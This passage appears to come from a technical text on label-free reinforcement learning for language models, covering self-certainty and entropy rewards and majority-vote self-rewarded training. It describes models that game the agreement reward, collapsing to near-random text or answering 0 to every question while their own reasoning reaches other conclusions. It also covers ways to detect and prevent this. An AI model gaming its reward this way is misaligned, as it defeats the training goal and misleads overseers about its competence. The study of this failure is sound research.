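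*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) describes Intuitor, a method that replaces the external reward in GRPO with a measure of the model's own certainty. Intuitor samples several answers to each question and favours those in which the model was most certain. The measure, called self-certainty, is based on how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform.

Most methods of this kind also replace the task reward R rather than adding to it, so Bahrpeyma's distinction implies that the guarantees for added terms do not apply to them.

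*No Free Lunch* (2025) analyses a similar reward, the negative of the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. It proves that maximising this reward is the same as minimising the entropy of the policy. Many designers do the reverse, rewarding entropy to keep a model exploring. The reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, so a model that gives one wrong answer with complete certainty scores as well as one that always gives the right answer.

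Self-certainty, unlike the entropy reward, has no upper limit. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a self-certainty of 0.51, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61. Each further tenfold cut in the smaller probability adds about 1.15. Over the same change from 0.9 to 0.99, the entropy reward rises only from −0.33 to −0.06, and it can't exceed zero. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, but some answer is always more certain than the others, so the pressure towards certainty doesn't fade by itself. The pressure from ACWI's standardised curiosity bonus doesn't fade by itself either.

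Another reward signal is agreement among a model's own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each mathematics problem 32 times. Self-Rewarded Training (SRT) treats the most common final answer as correct and gives a reward of 1 to each response that reached it and 0 to the rest. After each update, the model produces new answers, which are used for a new vote.

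At first this worked well. At its best, SRT roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy on three sets of competition problems that the model had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained on the correct answers. It also improved majority-vote accuracy when the model trained on the test problems without their answers.

The third training set, DAPO, has 17,398 competition problems. For the first 400 to 600 steps, accuracy rose as quickly as it did for a model trained on correct answers. It then fell sharply, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving. Shafayat and colleagues saw a similar collapse on one of the other sets when they trained for more than two passes through the data.

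### Why agreement helps before it fails

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a given prompt, a reward for matching the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

Suppose a training set has 100 problems. On 60 of them, the model's most common answer is correct, and the model gives it half the time. On the other 40, the model gives the correct answer 20% of the time, but a wrong answer is more common. Average accuracy starts at 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%. Once training makes the model always give its initially most common answer, accuracy rises by 22 points to 60%, but the model no longer solves any of the 40 harder problems.

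In this example, a majority vote would have been right on 60 problems from the start, so the gain comes from making a single response as good as the vote. The example leaves out that learning can also carry over between problems, which may explain why Shafayat and colleagues saw majority-vote accuracy improve too.

The proof applies to each prompt separately, so it doesn't imply that accuracy will fall on problems where the majority is right. Yet Shafayat and colleagues found that after the collapse, the model produced nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. They point out that this is an optimal policy for SRT, because identical answers always agree. A model that solved every problem would also earn the maximum reward, but when the problems are hard, repeating one answer is easier to learn than solving them.

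SRT's reward can't distinguish the two outcomes. In the DAPO run, the training reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped as accuracy fell. Agreement was a proxy that correlated with correctness under the original model, but the correlation broke when training moved the model far from its original behaviour.

A newer example shows that a model's reasoning can stay sound after its final answers collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward. By step 846, the model gave 0 as its final answer to unrelated questions. On a question about the amount of sucrose in a solution, its reasoning correctly arrived at 68.4 grams. On another about the top speed of a wheel, its reasoning contained the correct formula. Both responses earned the full reward because every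 other response to the same question also ended with 0.

In these two responses, the model had learned to ignore its own conclusion when giving its final answer, whereas the model in Shafayat and colleagues' run produced random text. Someone who read only the reasoning would miss the problem, and scoring only the final answers would make it look as if the model had forgotten its science.

### Preventing the collapse

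The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy collapses. Shafayat and colleagues recommend checking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers and keeping the best version of the model. This requires far less labelled data than training on correct answers. With 100 problems, measured accuracy typically has a sampling error of up to 5 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to find the exact peak. Stopping early also gives up any later improvement. On DAPO, SRT at its peak reached about 75% of the final performance of training on correct answers.

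Some warning signs can be detected without labels. The sudden jumps in reward and KL divergence are visible in the training log. A program could also compare final answers across problems. If 12 of 16 unrelated problems in a batch have the same majority answer, the model is probably no longer responding to the questions. This check would catch a model that answers 0 to everything, but not one that has settled on a different wrong answer for each problem.

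A KL penalty can prevent the collapse only if it is strong enough. Shafayat and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 in most of their runs. At that coefficient, if a model can raise its agreement from 0.6 to 1 by always giving the same answer, the gain of 0.4 offsets the penalty for a total divergence of 400 over the whole response. The KL-based penalty in *Two is better than one* did prevent a collapse, but a stronger penalty also limits how much the model can learn.

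When some correct answers are available, the designer can add agreement to the task reward R rather than replace R with it. With a reward of R + β × agreement, a correct answer in the minority earns 1 and a wrong answer in the majority earns β. As long as β is below 1, a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, so answering every problem correctly remains the best policy. This follows without an invariance theorem because R is either 0 or 1 for a checked answer and agreement can't exceed 1.

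The agreement reward still affects learning on problems the model has never solved. If all 32 answers are wrong, only agreement distinguishes them, and even a tiny weight has its full effect under GRPO, as with the format reward. This pushes the model towards its most common wrong answer and makes it less likely to find the right one. The program can avoid this by leaving out the agreement reward whenever none of the model's answers to a checked problem is correct, but it can't identify these cases when the correct answer is unknown.
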